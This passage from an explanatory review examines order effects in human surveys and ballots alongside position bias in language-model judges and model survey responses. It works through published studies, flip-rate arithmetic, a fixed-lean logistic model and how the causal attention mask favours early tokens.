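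At least one judge argued both ways about the same detail. In one pair, the flawed design left certain failures out of a win-rate calculation. The judge wrote that this raised "a red flag" when the sound design came first, but that it dealt with the problem perfectly when the flawed design came first. This would be consistent with the judge looking for reasons to support the first option, as people reading a card do in Krosnick's account, though a single example can't show how common this is.

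Order also affected the judges when it didn't change their verdicts. Ebadian and colleagues found that, on pairs a judge got right in both orders, several models reported less confidence and reasoned for longer when the sound design came second. The pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models and visible in GPT-5.5, but much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The extra reasoning didn't fully explain the lower confidence, because several models also reasoned for longer on pairs where their confidence stayed the same. A flip rate misses these cases because it counts only the pairs where order changed the winner.

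## People and models given the same tasks

Telephone polls and swap tests differ in many ways, so a difference in order effects between them could come from the respondent or from the task. Some researchers have therefore had people and models judge the same pairs of answers, and others have given models survey questions written for people.

### Raters and judges comparing the same answers

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, had 16 language models judge pairs of answers to 50 questions, with each pair shown in both orders. They also paid 75 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to judge a sample of the pairs. One question asked whether basil is safe from hypervitaminosis D, a disease caused by too much vitamin D. The worker opened answer A, then answer B, and had to choose the one that better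 fitted the question and a reference answer, with no option to declare a tie. Each worker judged 15 pairs in both orders.

Koo and colleagues report an order bias of 0.20 for people and 0.32 for Vicuna 13B, and conclude that people are less biased than model judges on average. But random choice gives about 0.25 on this measure, because tossing a coin for every verdict picks the first-shown answer in both orders a quarter of the time, and the second-shown answer in both orders another quarter. The human figure is below this chance level, which makes it hard to interpret.

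Vicuna's 0.32 is the share of pairs on which it chose the first-shown answer both times. It chose the second-shown answer both times on another 17%, so its flip rate was 49% and its net lean was 15 points towards the first. Koo and colleagues give only the worse of the two directions in their comparison. If they did the same for people, the share in the other direction could be anything from 0 to 20%:

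| Flips in the worse direction | Flips in the other direction | Flip rate | Net lean | Position-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 20 points | 0.10 |
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 10 points | 0.05 |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 0 points | 0 |

The workers in the last row have no position bias and could produce these numbers by guessing on 80% of the pairs and judging the rest on quality. The workers in the first row favor one position more heavily than Vicuna does. The published figure is consistent with either row and with anything in between. The three workers who judged each pair agreed only modestly with one another, so they plausibly guessed often.

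The paper's appendix could also be read to mean that 0.20 covers both directions, which would make the flip rate 20%. Either way, the workers flipped on between 20% and 40% of pairs, less often than Vicuna did or than they would have by tossing a coin.

Whether people did better than models depends on the model. GPT-4 chose the first-shown answer both times on 17% of pairs and the second-shown answer both times on 6%, so its flip rate was 23%. The larger of its two rates was slightly lower than the larger of the workers' two rates. For each of the other 15 models, the larger rate was above 20%. Vicuna 7B chose the first-shown answer both times on 58% of pairs, and Vicuna 33B did so on 95%.

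The conditions also differed slightly between people and models. Each worker saw both orders of a pair within one batch of 30 comparisons, so some may have repeated a choice they remembered, which the models could not do. On the other hand, the workers earned $2.50 per batch, or about 8 cents per comparison, which gave them a reason to hurry.

### Raters who could declare a tie

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, had people and GPT-4 make the same 21,690 comparisons between answers from 30 models in ten Indian languages. For each comparison, three native speakers used a smartphone to vote for the first answer, the second answer or a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. The majority vote counted as the human verdict. GPT-4 received similar instructions.

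The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the answers swapped. On average, human and GPT-4 verdicts each stayed the same more than 90% of the time. Neither the humans nor GPT-4 favoured one position overall.

That makes the human flip rate less than half the lowest rate compatible with Koo and colleagues' figure. Part of the difference may come from the majority vote, which hides individual inconsistency. Suppose each of three voters picks X 90% of the time, whatever the order. A single voter would name a different winner on 18% of swapped pairs, but a majority of three would on only about 5%.

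The pairs may also have been easier, because they included comparisons between GPT-4o, which was consistently among the best models, and small open models that ranked at the bottom in every language. Having to explain a choice aloud may have made people think harder about it.

A tie option also affects measured consistency, because a rater who sees no difference can choose a tie in both orders and count as consistent. When Koo and colleagues added a tie option to their prompt, Vicuna rated 99% of pairs as ties and its order bias fell to zero, although it had practically stopped judging. GPT-4 rated 1% of pairs as ties, and its order-bias figure for the first-shown answer barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.15.

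In Watts and colleagues' study, GPT-4 again declared ties less often than people did. The difference was clearest when human raters judged that both answers contained hallucinations (false or made-up statements). GPT-4 picked a winner in 87% of these cases, compared with 53% for people. The researchers read some examples and found that a confidently presented hallucination could mislead GPT-4, while people were better at spotting it.

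The rule for combining votes exaggerates this gap. If one person voted for the first answer, one for the second and one for a tie, the result counted as a tie. Suppose each rater independently picks the first answer 35% of the time, the second 35% and a tie 30%. Each rater then names a winner in 70% of cases, but the three together name one in only 56%. Individual raters may therefore have been more decisive than the 53% figure suggests, though probably not as decisive as GPT-4.

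GPT-4 could pick a winner between two false answers without being influenced by their order. If it chose whichever answer sounded more confident, for example, it would choose the same one in both orders. Finding out whether order decided any of these verdicts would require GPT-4's flip rate on the hallucinated pairs alone, but Watts and colleagues report consistency only for all the swapped pairs together.

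### Survey questions with the options reversed

In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues reversed the answer options in 271 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center's panel of American adults. One question asked how important having children is for a woman to live a fulfilling life, with options running from "essential" to "not important". They put both versions of each question to nine models and collected 50 answers to each. They then checked whether the models shifted towards the options at the top of the list, as people had in earlier experiments with written surveys, but they did not put the reversed questions to people.

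Three of the models were base versions of Llama 2, trained only to predict text, and three were chat versions, trained further to follow instructions and please human raters. Solar was another version of Llama 2 70B trained to follow instructions, and the last two models were versions of GPT-3.5. The right-hand column below is from a separate test of uncertainty.

| Model | Average shift, in points | Correlation between uncertainty and size of shift |
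|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +24.9 | −0.50 |
| Llama 2 13B | +45.8 | −0.66 |
| Llama 2 70B | +5.1 | −0.14 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −9.8 | −0.32 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | −9.3 | −0.32 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | −0.5 (not significant) | +0.47 |
| Solar | +9.7 | +0.25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.7 (not significant) | +0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −11.1 | +0.28 |

The article doesn't make clear whether a positive shift means primacy or recency. It treats a positive shift as the human-like result, which would be primacy. But its formula takes the number of people or models choosing the fourth option in the reversed list and subtracts the number choosing the first option in the original list. In a four-option question, those are the same option, so a positive shift would mean that more chose it when it came last, which is recency.

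According to the appendix, the researchers converted the answers to the reversed version back to the original order before the analysis. If they did this before applying the formula, the formula compares two different options, each at the top of its list, and doesn't measure an order effect. Changing one letter in the formula would make it match the text, so a misprint is plausible, but the published version doesn't show whether there is one.

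Four models shifted significantly in one direction and three in the other. If these numbers measure order effects, the models can't all have shared the tendency of people reading a list, whichever sign means primacy.

The two largest shifts, from Llama 2 7B and 13B, are the least informative about how a model weighs options, because these models rarely replied with one of the letters offered. The 7B version needed about 7,000 outputs to produce 50 usable answers to a question, and the 13B version about 5,700. Their results describe only the small fraction of outputs that contained a usable answer.

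A model's answers could be unstable even when reversing the options caused only a small average shift. Reversing the options moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by less than 3 points, but scrambling letters inside the words of the question moved them by 16. For Llama 2 70B chat, the shifts were half a point and 15 points. The researchers chose these misspellings because people read through them without changing their answers. Some of the apparent order effects in models may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

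Tjuatja and colleagues also tried having the models write out their reasoning before answering, and found little change. Satisficing theory predicts that more thought should weaken an order effect, so this result is slight evidence against applying the theory to these models. But the models were weak at reasoning by current standards. GPT-4 might have been a better test, but it gave no usable answer to nearly a quarter of the questions, often because it began by stating that it was a language model.

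### Do uncertain models shift more?

If order effects come from having little basis for a choice, a model should shift more on questions where it is less certain. Tjuatja and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each model's 50 answers to the original question were spread. Their measure is normalised entropy,

H = −(Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>) / log<sub>2</sub> n,

where n is the number of options and p<sub>i</sub> is the share of answers that went to option i. H is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time and 1 if it chooses all the options equally often. The researchers then calculated, for each model, the correlation between H and the size of the shift.

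The correlation was negative for five models and positive for four. Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that models differ from people, who are less affected by changes to a question when they are confident of their opinions. This claim about people is uncertain for order effects, since survey researchers have had trouble showing that people with settled attitudes are less affected by them.

Entropy in a single order is a flawed measure of uncertainty because it can't distinguish a model that consistently picks the same opinion from one that consistently picks the same position in the list. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) give an extreme case in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. They gave GPT-3.5 a set of psychology surveys about a thousand times. It described itself as politically conservative in 99.6% of runs, but when they reversed the options, it described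 itself as liberal in 99.3%. Its answers in either order alone would suggest almost no uncertainty about its politics.

Park and colleagues found that both the "conservative" and the "liberal" runs gave right-leaning answers to questions about morality, which is further evidence that the label didn't reflect a settled view. But for most of the other questions that GPT-3.5 answered almost unanimously, its answer stayed the same when the order changed. Low entropy in the same model's answers can therefore reflect a stable answer to one question and a strong position bias on another.

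A simple calculation shows how this could distort the correlation. Suppose a model has no preference between two options and chooses whichever comes first with probability p. An option's share is then p when it comes first and 1 − p when it comes last, so the shift is 2p − 1 in size. The table shows what happens as the position bias gets stronger:

| Probability of choosing the first option | Entropy in one order | Size of the shift | Entropy of both orders combined |
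|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 points | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 40 points | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 80 points | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 98 points | 1.00 |

The model's answers are equally uninformed in every row, but its measured uncertainty falls as its order effect grows. If the strength of the bias varies from question to question, that variation alone will produce a negative correlation between measured uncertainty and order effect.

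The two models with the largest average shifts, Llama 2 7B and 13B, also have the most negative correlations, and the model with the smallest shift, Llama 2 70B chat, has the most positive. The pattern is weaker between these extremes, where some models with shifts of about 10 points have positive correlations and others have negative ones. The negative correlations are therefore poor evidence that uncertainty reduces order effects in a model.

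Combining the answers from both orders before calculating entropy would fix the problem in the table but create the opposite one, because a large shift in answers when the options are reversed would spread out the combined answers and raise the measured uncertainty. Measuring uncertainty without a list would be safer, for example by asking the model to rate each option in a separate prompt and seeing how close the ratings are. Even then, a positive correlation wouldn't establish satisficing, because any steady preference for a position changes more answers when the options are rated closely.

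### Nine models that favoured the last option

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, report a much more uniform result. They asked nine models, including versions of Llama, Gemini, Mistral and Qwen, 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values. Each model answered each version of a question 25 times. All nine chose the option originally listed first more often when it was listed last.

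For Llama-3.1-8B, the option's share increased by more than 2,000%, to at least 21 times its original size, so the option can have had no more than about 5% of the answers when it came first.

Rupprecht and colleagues compare the models' recency effect with that of people who hear the options read aloud. The comparison suits lists of separate options better than it suits this survey, where many questions use rating scales. If Krosnick is right that people favour the early end of a scale even when they hear it, the models' recency on scales doesn't match how people answer either written or spoken surveys.

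The design also leaves some doubt about what caused the shift. In the original version of a question about the importance of family, the answers run from "very important" to "not important at all", followed by "don't know". The researchers reversed the whole list, so "don't know" moved from last place to first, which may change how a model treats the other answers. The reversal also tested only one end of the scale fully, since "very important" moved from first place to fifth but "not important at all" moved only from fourth to second. Reversing the four real answers and leaving "don't know" at the end would have avoided both problems.

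The wording stayed the same, so the question still mentioned "very important" first even when the list put it last. Smyth and colleagues varied these two orders separately in surveys of people. The same design would show whether models respond to the order of the list or to its mismatch with the question.

The study rules out a bias toward particular labels as the explanation, which Tjuatja and colleagues could not do. Each answer kept its number when it moved, so "very important" was 1 in both versions, and a bias toward the number 1 can't explain why that answer's share rose. In the earlier study, the first option was always A, so a bias toward that letter would have looked like primacy. This difference in labels, along with the different models and questions, may help explain why one study found order effects in a single direction and the other found them in both.

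Rupprecht and colleagues also added a plea to the prompt, telling the model that the question was very important to their research and that it had better not refuse to answer. A plea like this might motivate a person, and satisficing theory says that greater motivation should reduce order effects. With the plea, some models refused more often and others less often. The researchers didn't combine it with the reversed options, so its influence on the order effect remains untested.

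### The separate studies on one scale

Position-bias scores allow a rough comparison between studies of people and studies of model judges, but only when each choice has two options. This requirement excludes the surveys of models above and the card listing children's qualities.

| Who chose | What they chose between | Net lean | Position-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup's telephone respondents, average | Two spoken options | 2.19 points to the last | 0.011 |
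| Ohio voters, races with significant primacy | Two candidates | 2.74 points to the first | 0.014 |
| Workers in Koo and colleagues | Two written answers | 0 to 20 points, direction unknown | 0 to 0.10 |
| GPT-4 in Koo and colleagues | Two written answers | 11 points to the first | 0.055 |
| Vicuna 13B in Koo and colleagues | Two written answers | 15 points to the first | 0.075 |
| Median of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges | Two written answers | About 9 points, either direction | 0.045 |

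By these figures, the typical judge's lean is about four times that of Gallup's respondents. The real gap could be much smaller, because the Gallup average keeps the sign of each shift, and experiments that leaned in opposite directions partly cancel out. The judges' scores have no signs, so they can't cancel in this way.

Ignoring the direction of the shifts in the Gallup experiments would raise their average. About 37% of the experiments showed a shift towards the first option. If those shifts averaged 2.5 points, the mean absolute shift would be 2.19 + 2 × 0.37 × 2.5, or about 4 points, which corresponds to a score of 0.020. Part of that increase would come from sampling error. With Gallup's sample sizes, a question with no order effect would still show a shift of nearly 3 points on average, in one direction or the other.

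Ties could shrink the gap, because they can inflate the judges' scores but not the Gallup figures. An unbiased judge that declared a tie on 9% of pairs could score 0.045, the same as the median.

The difference in tasks is the hardest to adjust for. Gallup's respondents heard short options, mostly about subjects in the news, while the judges read two complete answers to a question. GPT-4's results show how much the task can matter. When Zheng and colleagues gave it pairs of very similar answers, it favoured the first by 25 points, which corresponds to a score of about 0.125. Its score was 0.055 on Koo and colleagues' more varied pairs, and it had no particular lean on Watts and colleagues' pairs. This range is more than three times the gap between the Gallup average and the median judge, although the prompts and versions of GPT-4 also differed.

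## Does lack of information explain the models' order effects?

Respondents and voters seem most sensitive to order when they have little else to base a choice on. Li (2025) argues in *Old Experience Helps* that language models satisfice like hurried respondents, relying on superficial patterns such as the order of the options, especially when they can't tell which answer fits.

Li had three sizes of Llama 3.1 read the abstracts of 816 biomedical papers and label each paper's main contribution as an interesting hypothesis, a technical advance or a new finding. Li then applied three checks from survey practice: giving the options different letters, reordering the options while each kept its letter, and asking which contributions were *not* the main one. The smallest model changed between 10.5% and 25.4% of its labels, depending on the check, and the largest changed more than 5% on average.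 Labels generally changed most often on the 62 papers that experts had called interesting hypotheses, the rarest category.

These results show that the models' answers were unstable, but not that the models were saving effort. Each model had to reply with a single token, so it did the same amount of computation for any two abstracts of the same length, even if one was harder to judge. The amount of useful information could still differ between abstracts, so this kind of experiment can test only the part of the claim about information. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a more cautious version of the claim, in which position bias may be a sign of uncertainty in the model.

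If lack of information causes order effects in model judges, the effects should be larger when two answers are close in quality, when the question is hard and when the judge is weak. They should also disappear when the judge can declare a tie, because a judge with no reason to prefer either answer no longer has to pick one.

### Close answers, hard questions and weak judges

The usual evidence on close answers comes from *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which gave 15 judges pairs of answers in both orders. The pairs compared one of 30 models with Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench, and one of 10 models with a human on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. On both benchmarks, each judge was more consistent when the gap in quality was larger.

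But Shi and colleagues calculated the quality gap from the same verdicts that they used to measure consistency. Leaving ties aside, let W be the share of pairs that a model wins in both orders, L the share it loses in both, and F the share on which the judge flips. Their win rate counts a flip as half a win, and the gap is the distance of the win rate from one half:

gap = |W + F/2 − 1/2| = |W − L| / 2.

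Since W, L and F add up to 1, the gap can't be larger than (1 − F)/2. If the judge flips 60% of the time on a model, that model's gap can be at most 0.2, however good or bad its answers are.

Suppose two models are equally good, and each wins 80% of the pairs on which the judge is consistent. If the judge flips on 10% of the pairs for one model, that model wins 72% and loses 18%, so its gap is 0.27. If the judge flips on 50% of the pairs for the other, that model wins 40% and loses 10%, so its gap is 0.15. The flips alone make the second model look closer to its opponent. Closeness and flips may still be truly related, but showing this requires a separate measure of quality, such as people's votes.

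Shi and colleagues also found more position bias on pairs that the judges disagreed about. Disagreement is a less circular measure of difficulty, because it doesn't rely on one judge's flips. However, position bias can itself cause disagreement, since two judges that lean towards opposite positions will disagree about a close pair. Prompt length was only weakly related to position bias, which is evidence against a memory limit as the main cause.

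Most judges also flip more often on harder benchmarks, but a judge can still have a preference when a question is hard. Stephan and colleagues had language models judge pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. Llama 3.1 70B classified 90% of pairs correctly on grade-school problems and 61% on competition problems. The judges often chose the stronger model's solution even when only the weaker model's was correct, and their accuracy on those pairs was often below 20%. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from features of the writing, such as part-of-speech patterns.

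A judge that can't check the mathematics may choose the solution that reads better, whichever order the two appear in. It may also go by length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a strong preference for longer answers in cheap judges but none in the most advanced ones. Not knowing the right answer leads to an order effect only if the judge finds no other basis for choosing.

The evidence on weaker judges is mixed. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three judges compared 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them, Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Randomness can't explain Llama's figure, because a judge that ignored order and picked its verdicts at random would be inconsistent on at most two-thirds of pairs, even if ties were allowed.

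The Qwen model has half as many parameters as the Llama model but is newer, so size alone is a poor guide. More capable judges are also not always more consistent. In the DevBench tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus was consistent on 69% of pairs, compared with 76% for the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Judges that can declare a tie

In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on real pairs of answers and, in 4,000 comparisons, on pairs of identical answers. The judges had to answer briefly, without reasoning, and could choose among five verdicts, from a strong win for answer A (+2) to a strong win for answer B (−2), with a tie in the middle.

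For 500 candidate answers, the researchers also gave each judge the comparison in both orders. If *q* is the judge's average preference for the candidate and *b* is its lean towards the first position, the average verdict is *q* + *b* when the candidate comes first and −*q* + *b* when it comes second, so the midpoint of the two is *b*.

| Judge | Ties on identical answers | Lean on real pairs (positive means towards the first) |
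|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 95.8% | −0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | −0.33 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 42.3% | +0.89 |

DeepSeek and Qwen nearly always chose the tie option when the two answers were identical, but they still leaned towards the second answer when the answers differed. Order effects can change which answer a developer selects. In a tournament among four answers, with the earlier-listed answer always shown first in each pair, DeepSeek chose the last-listed answer 44.6% of the time and Nemotron chose the first-listed answer 67.5% of the time. Without an order effect, each figure would be about 25%.

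One defence of the low-information account is that identical answers are an easy case, because a judge can detect that the texts match and that neither is better. When two different answers are similar in quality, the judge may be unable to tell which is better, and this could lead it to choose by position. If so, the ties on identical answers show only that the judges can detect duplicates.

A constant lean could also produce this pattern, provided the judge calls small differences a tie. Suppose a judge adds 0.4 to the second answer's score and calls a tie when the resulting scores differ by less than 0.5. Two identical answers then differ by 0.4, so the judge calls a tie. Now suppose X is better than Y by 0.3. When X comes second, it wins by 0.7. When X comes first, Y is ahead by only 0.1, so the order changes the verdict to a tie.

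Other judges also show order effects when they can declare ties. Claude Haiku 4.5 could declare ties in *BayesJudge* but still leaned overwhelmingly towards the second summary. In Shi and colleagues' DevBench tests, which also allowed ties, Claude 3 Haiku was consistent on only 23% of pairs.

### Votes that split evenly

A set of verdicts can also be tied even though no single verdict is a tie. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, had judges compare the same two answers four times, in both orders under each of two wordings of the instructions. When each answer won two of the four comparisons, they looked at which comparisons each had won.

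The votes may split evenly because each wording favours a different answer regardless of order, or because the judge follows position. If the judge picks the first-shown answer all four times, each answer gets two votes because each was shown first twice. In a mixed split, the judge picks the first-shown answer under one wording and the second-shown answer under the other. The table gives the number of splits of each kind in 3,200 votes.

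| Judge and temperature | Always the first-shown answer | Always the second-shown answer | A different answer for each wording | Mixed positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, temperature 1 | 357 | 29 | 100 | 115 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, temperature 0 | 905 | 4 | 1 | 19 |
| Gemma4-31B, temperature 1 | 221 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma4-31B, temperature 0 | 233 | 12 | 2 | 3 |

If order made no difference, the judge would follow the same position under both wordings about as often as different positions. At temperature 0, Qwen followed the same position in 909 splits and different positions in 19. Order therefore caused almost all of its evenly split votes. But the first-shown answer was always called A, so the judge may have been following the label instead of the position.

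Qwen chose confidently by position each time, although the 2–2 result alone could suggest that it was undecided between the answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of even splits by 36.8 percentage points on pairs where its verdicts had been close to evenly divided, and by 0.7 points where it had clearly favoured the correct answer. This fits the idea that position matters when a judge has no strong preference.

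A hint in the prompt could also shift the judges' position preference. Feng and colleagues added a false statement that the better candidate was usually B. In a test at temperature 1, the share of votes in which Qwen always followed the first position fell from 11.0% to 4.2%, and the share in which it always followed the second rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. The opposite hint had no clear overall effect on Gemma's splits. A judge with little information has good reason to use such a hint, as North Carolina voters did when they treated ballot order as a clue to party. But the hint would have a similar effect if it simply added a small bonus for one position.

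### Survey questions that give a model nothing to go on

A model has no sex, income or health insurance to report, so questions about a respondent's own life are an extreme case of low information. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, asked 43 models 25 such questions from the American Community Survey. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer, then averaged it over different orders of the options.

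With the options in their usual order, the models, especially the smaller ones, tended strongly to choose whichever answer was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over the orders, the base models gave nearly equal probabilities to every answer, regardless of the question or the model's size. Models trained to follow instructions varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to equal probabilities than to the census results. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were still closer to equal probabilities on 19 of the 25 questions.

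The result suggests that the base models had little basis for their answers beyond labels and order. It doesn't quite prove this, because averaging over both orders can hide a preference when position bias is strong. Suppose a model would choose one of two answers 73% of the time if order had no influence, but has a very strong bias towards the first option. It might choose that answer 99% of the time when it comes first and 5% when it comes last. The average is 52%, which looks like no preference.

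This is a plausible problem for the small models, whose bias was strongest. It is less plausible for the large base models, which had weaker biases and still gave nearly equal probabilities after averaging. Those models probably lacked a preference. But the study didn't include questions that the models could answer for comparison, so it doesn't show that lack of information made their bias stronger.

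### A fixed lean produces the same results

Any steady preference for a position changes verdicts mainly on close pairs, and a simple model shows how large the difference can be. Let *q* be how much better the first-shown answer seems to the judge than the second, and let *b* be a fixed bonus for coming first. Suppose the probability of choosing the first answer is a logistic function of their sum:

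P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*q* + *b*)</sup>).

When the better answer comes second, *q* is negative. The table shows what happens when *b* is always 0.4:

| Size of the quality gap | Better answer wins when first | Better answer wins when second | Position-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 97% | 93% | 0.02 |

(In the top row the answers are equally good, so "better" refers to either one of the two.) The score is five times as large for equal answers as for a gap of 3, although the judge's lean and effort are the same in every row.

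The same reasoning applies to hard questions and weak judges. A question is hard for a judge if a real difference between the answers seems small to it. If a strong judge perceives a gap as 3 and a weak judge perceives it as 1, their scores in the table are 0.02 and 0.08, even though *b* is 0.4 for both. So more order effects on close pairs, on hard questions or in weak judges don't support satisficing over a fixed lean.

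Position bias can also make a judge look weak in the first place. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, studied statistical models that estimate how strongly a judge responds to differences in quality. If these models leave out position, they mistake part of the position bias for a lack of sensitivity. For close pairs, the estimate shrinks by a factor of about

1 − D²,

where D is the probability of choosing the first of two equally good answers minus the probability of choosing the second. A judge that chooses the first 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity is only about 36% of the true value.

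On one set of answers, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges for sensitivity when Liu and colleagues ignored position, and 15th when they included it. Researchers who use sensitivity estimates that ignore position to test whether weak judges have more position bias may be counting the same bias twice.

Lowering the temperature can make an order effect larger without changing the information the judge has. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the number of votes in which Qwen always followed one position rose from 386 to 909 when they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0 and kept the model and the pairs the same.

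A fixed lean would also explain this. The model divides *q* + *b* by the temperature before turning it into a probability. With a gap *q* of 0.2 and a bonus *b* of 0.4, the position-bias score is 0.10 at temperature 1 but 0.44 at temperature 0.1. Because the bonus is larger than the gap, the model always picks the first-shown answer as the temperature approaches 0.

### Does the lean itself grow?

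A more useful test of the low-information account is whether *b* increases when the judge has less information. If *b* stays the same, difficult pairs only reveal an existing preference for one position. If it increases, the judge relies more on position when it has less information, as the comparison with hurried respondents suggests.

Researchers can estimate *b* without knowing which answer is better. As in *BayesJudge*, they can compare an answer's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing) in the two orders. This cancels the difference in quality and leaves the lean.

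Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, show that this is sometimes possible even if the judge sees each pair in only one order. Suppose the judge compares X with Y, Y with Z, and Z with X, and always sees the first-named answer first. Adding the three log-odds cancels the differences in quality and leaves 3*b*.

The same approach doesn't work for every bias. Swapping two answers changes their positions but not their lengths, and *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that comparisons alone can't distinguish a judge's preference for long answers from a belief that those answers are better.

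A single fixed *b* for each judge describes verdicts fairly well. Liu and colleagues analysed 65,208 verdicts from four datasets and added *b* to a model that already included answer quality and each judge's sensitivity. This reduced the error in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%, measured by log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. However, this compares a fixed lean only with no lean. Cai and colleagues also use one value per judge in their analysis of 21 judges and more than 410,000 verdicts. Neither analysis can show whether *b* is larger on difficult pairs, because both use the same value for every pair.

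Gondara and colleagues' results for Nemotron give a rough indication. Its average lean towards the first position was 0.92 when the answers were identical and 0.89 on real pairs, so it hardly changed when there was a difference to find. But Nemotron was also poor at finding differences. Its preferences had a correlation of only 0.10 with GPT-4's ratings of the answers, so it may have treated the real pairs as nearly identical.

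Some judges' leans do change with the task. Shi and colleagues measured direction on a scale from −1 (entirely towards the first answer) to +1 (entirely towards the second). Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 0.30 on MT-Bench and −0.05 on DevBench. The low-information account doesn't predict this reversal, because smaller quality gaps should strengthen a fixed lean without changing its direction, so something else must have changed. The prompts were different, and only the DevBench prompt offered a tie.

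A better experiment would change the information while keeping the answers the same. A judge could compare two solutions to a mathematics problem in both orders, first without the correct result and then with it. Having the correct result should widen the quality gap the judge perceives. If *b* stayed the same, lack of information would only have exposed a fixed position bias, but if *b* shrank, the judge would have been relying more on position when it had less information.

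The researchers would need the model's probabilities or many repeated verdicts, because a judge that gives the same answer every time has no finite log-odds. They should also allow for other cues, such as length and style, which could give the judge a clear preference even when it can't solve the problem.

### The same problem in the evidence about people

Evidence that order matters more to poorly informed people has a similar weakness. In California, being listed first on the ballot gained Democrats about two points in primaries but almost nothing in general elections, where voters could choose by party. The difference may come from uninformed voters settling for the first name, but it would also appear if every voter had the same slight tendency to favor that name.

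Suppose *b* is 0.04 for every voter in a two-candidate race. If voters have no preference, as might happen in an obscure primary, a candidate gets 51% of the vote when listed first and 49% when listed last, a difference of 2 points. Suppose instead that party labels lead half the voters to strongly prefer one candidate (*q* = 4) and the other half to prefer the other equally strongly (*q* = −4). The difference falls to about 0.14 points because the labels make the choice easier, even though the lean *b* is still 0.04.

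A fixed lean could also explain why strong candidates in California's local elections gained more votes from being listed first than weak ones did. Adding 0.12 to the log-odds raises a candidate with 40% of the vote to 42.9%, but one with 15% only to 16.6%. The gain is largest for candidates near 50%, where more votes could easily go either way.

The same interpretation could apply to the Gallup results, in which difficult wording increased recency mainly among people without a college education. Complicated wording could make the two options seem more alike to those respondents, so that the same small lean toward the later option decided more of their answers.

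To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people who know a lot about both candidates and find them equally appealing with people who are just as undecided because they know almost nothing about either. If only closeness matters, order should affect both groups equally. In the internet experiment with hypothetical candidates, both ambivalence and lack of information were associated with larger order effects, but people with less information may also have had weaker preferences.

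Survey researchers have some evidence that doesn't depend on people's answers. Eye-tracking shows that people give later options less attention. To show that lack of information makes this worse, researchers would have to find that the same people skip more options when they know less about the subject.

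## Causes inside the models

Eye-tracking shows where survey respondents look, but not how they process what they read. Researchers can learn more about language models because they can calculate how much each part of a prompt affects the output, train small models on data they have designed, and switch off parts of a model to see whether the output changes. Most of this work is about recalling items from a list or predicting the next word, and only a little is about verdicts.

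### Attention and the causal mask

Most current language models are transformers, neural networks built around an operation called attention. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, and updates those numbers in a series of layers. In each layer, every token takes in information from other tokens. The model calculates a relevance score Z<sub>ij</sub> for token i and each token j that it can draw on, then turns the scores into weights:

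A<sub>ij</sub> = e<sup>Z<sub>ij</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> e<sup>Z<sub>ik</sub></sup>.

The weights are all above zero and add up to 1. The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This suits models that write one token at a time, because the later tokens don't exist yet.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that the causal mask gives early tokens more influence as the number of layers grows. For example, suppose a text has three tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and any tokens before it. After one layer, the second token is half made of the first, and the third is an equal mixture of all three. In the second layer, the third token again takes a third from each, so the first token's share of it rises from 1/3 to 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3, or about 61%.

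| Layers | Share from first token | Share from second token | Share from third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | 79% | 18% | 4% |

With enough layers, the first token's share approaches 100%. The first token can attend only to itself, so it takes in no information from other tokens, while every later token takes in more from the tokens before it at each layer.

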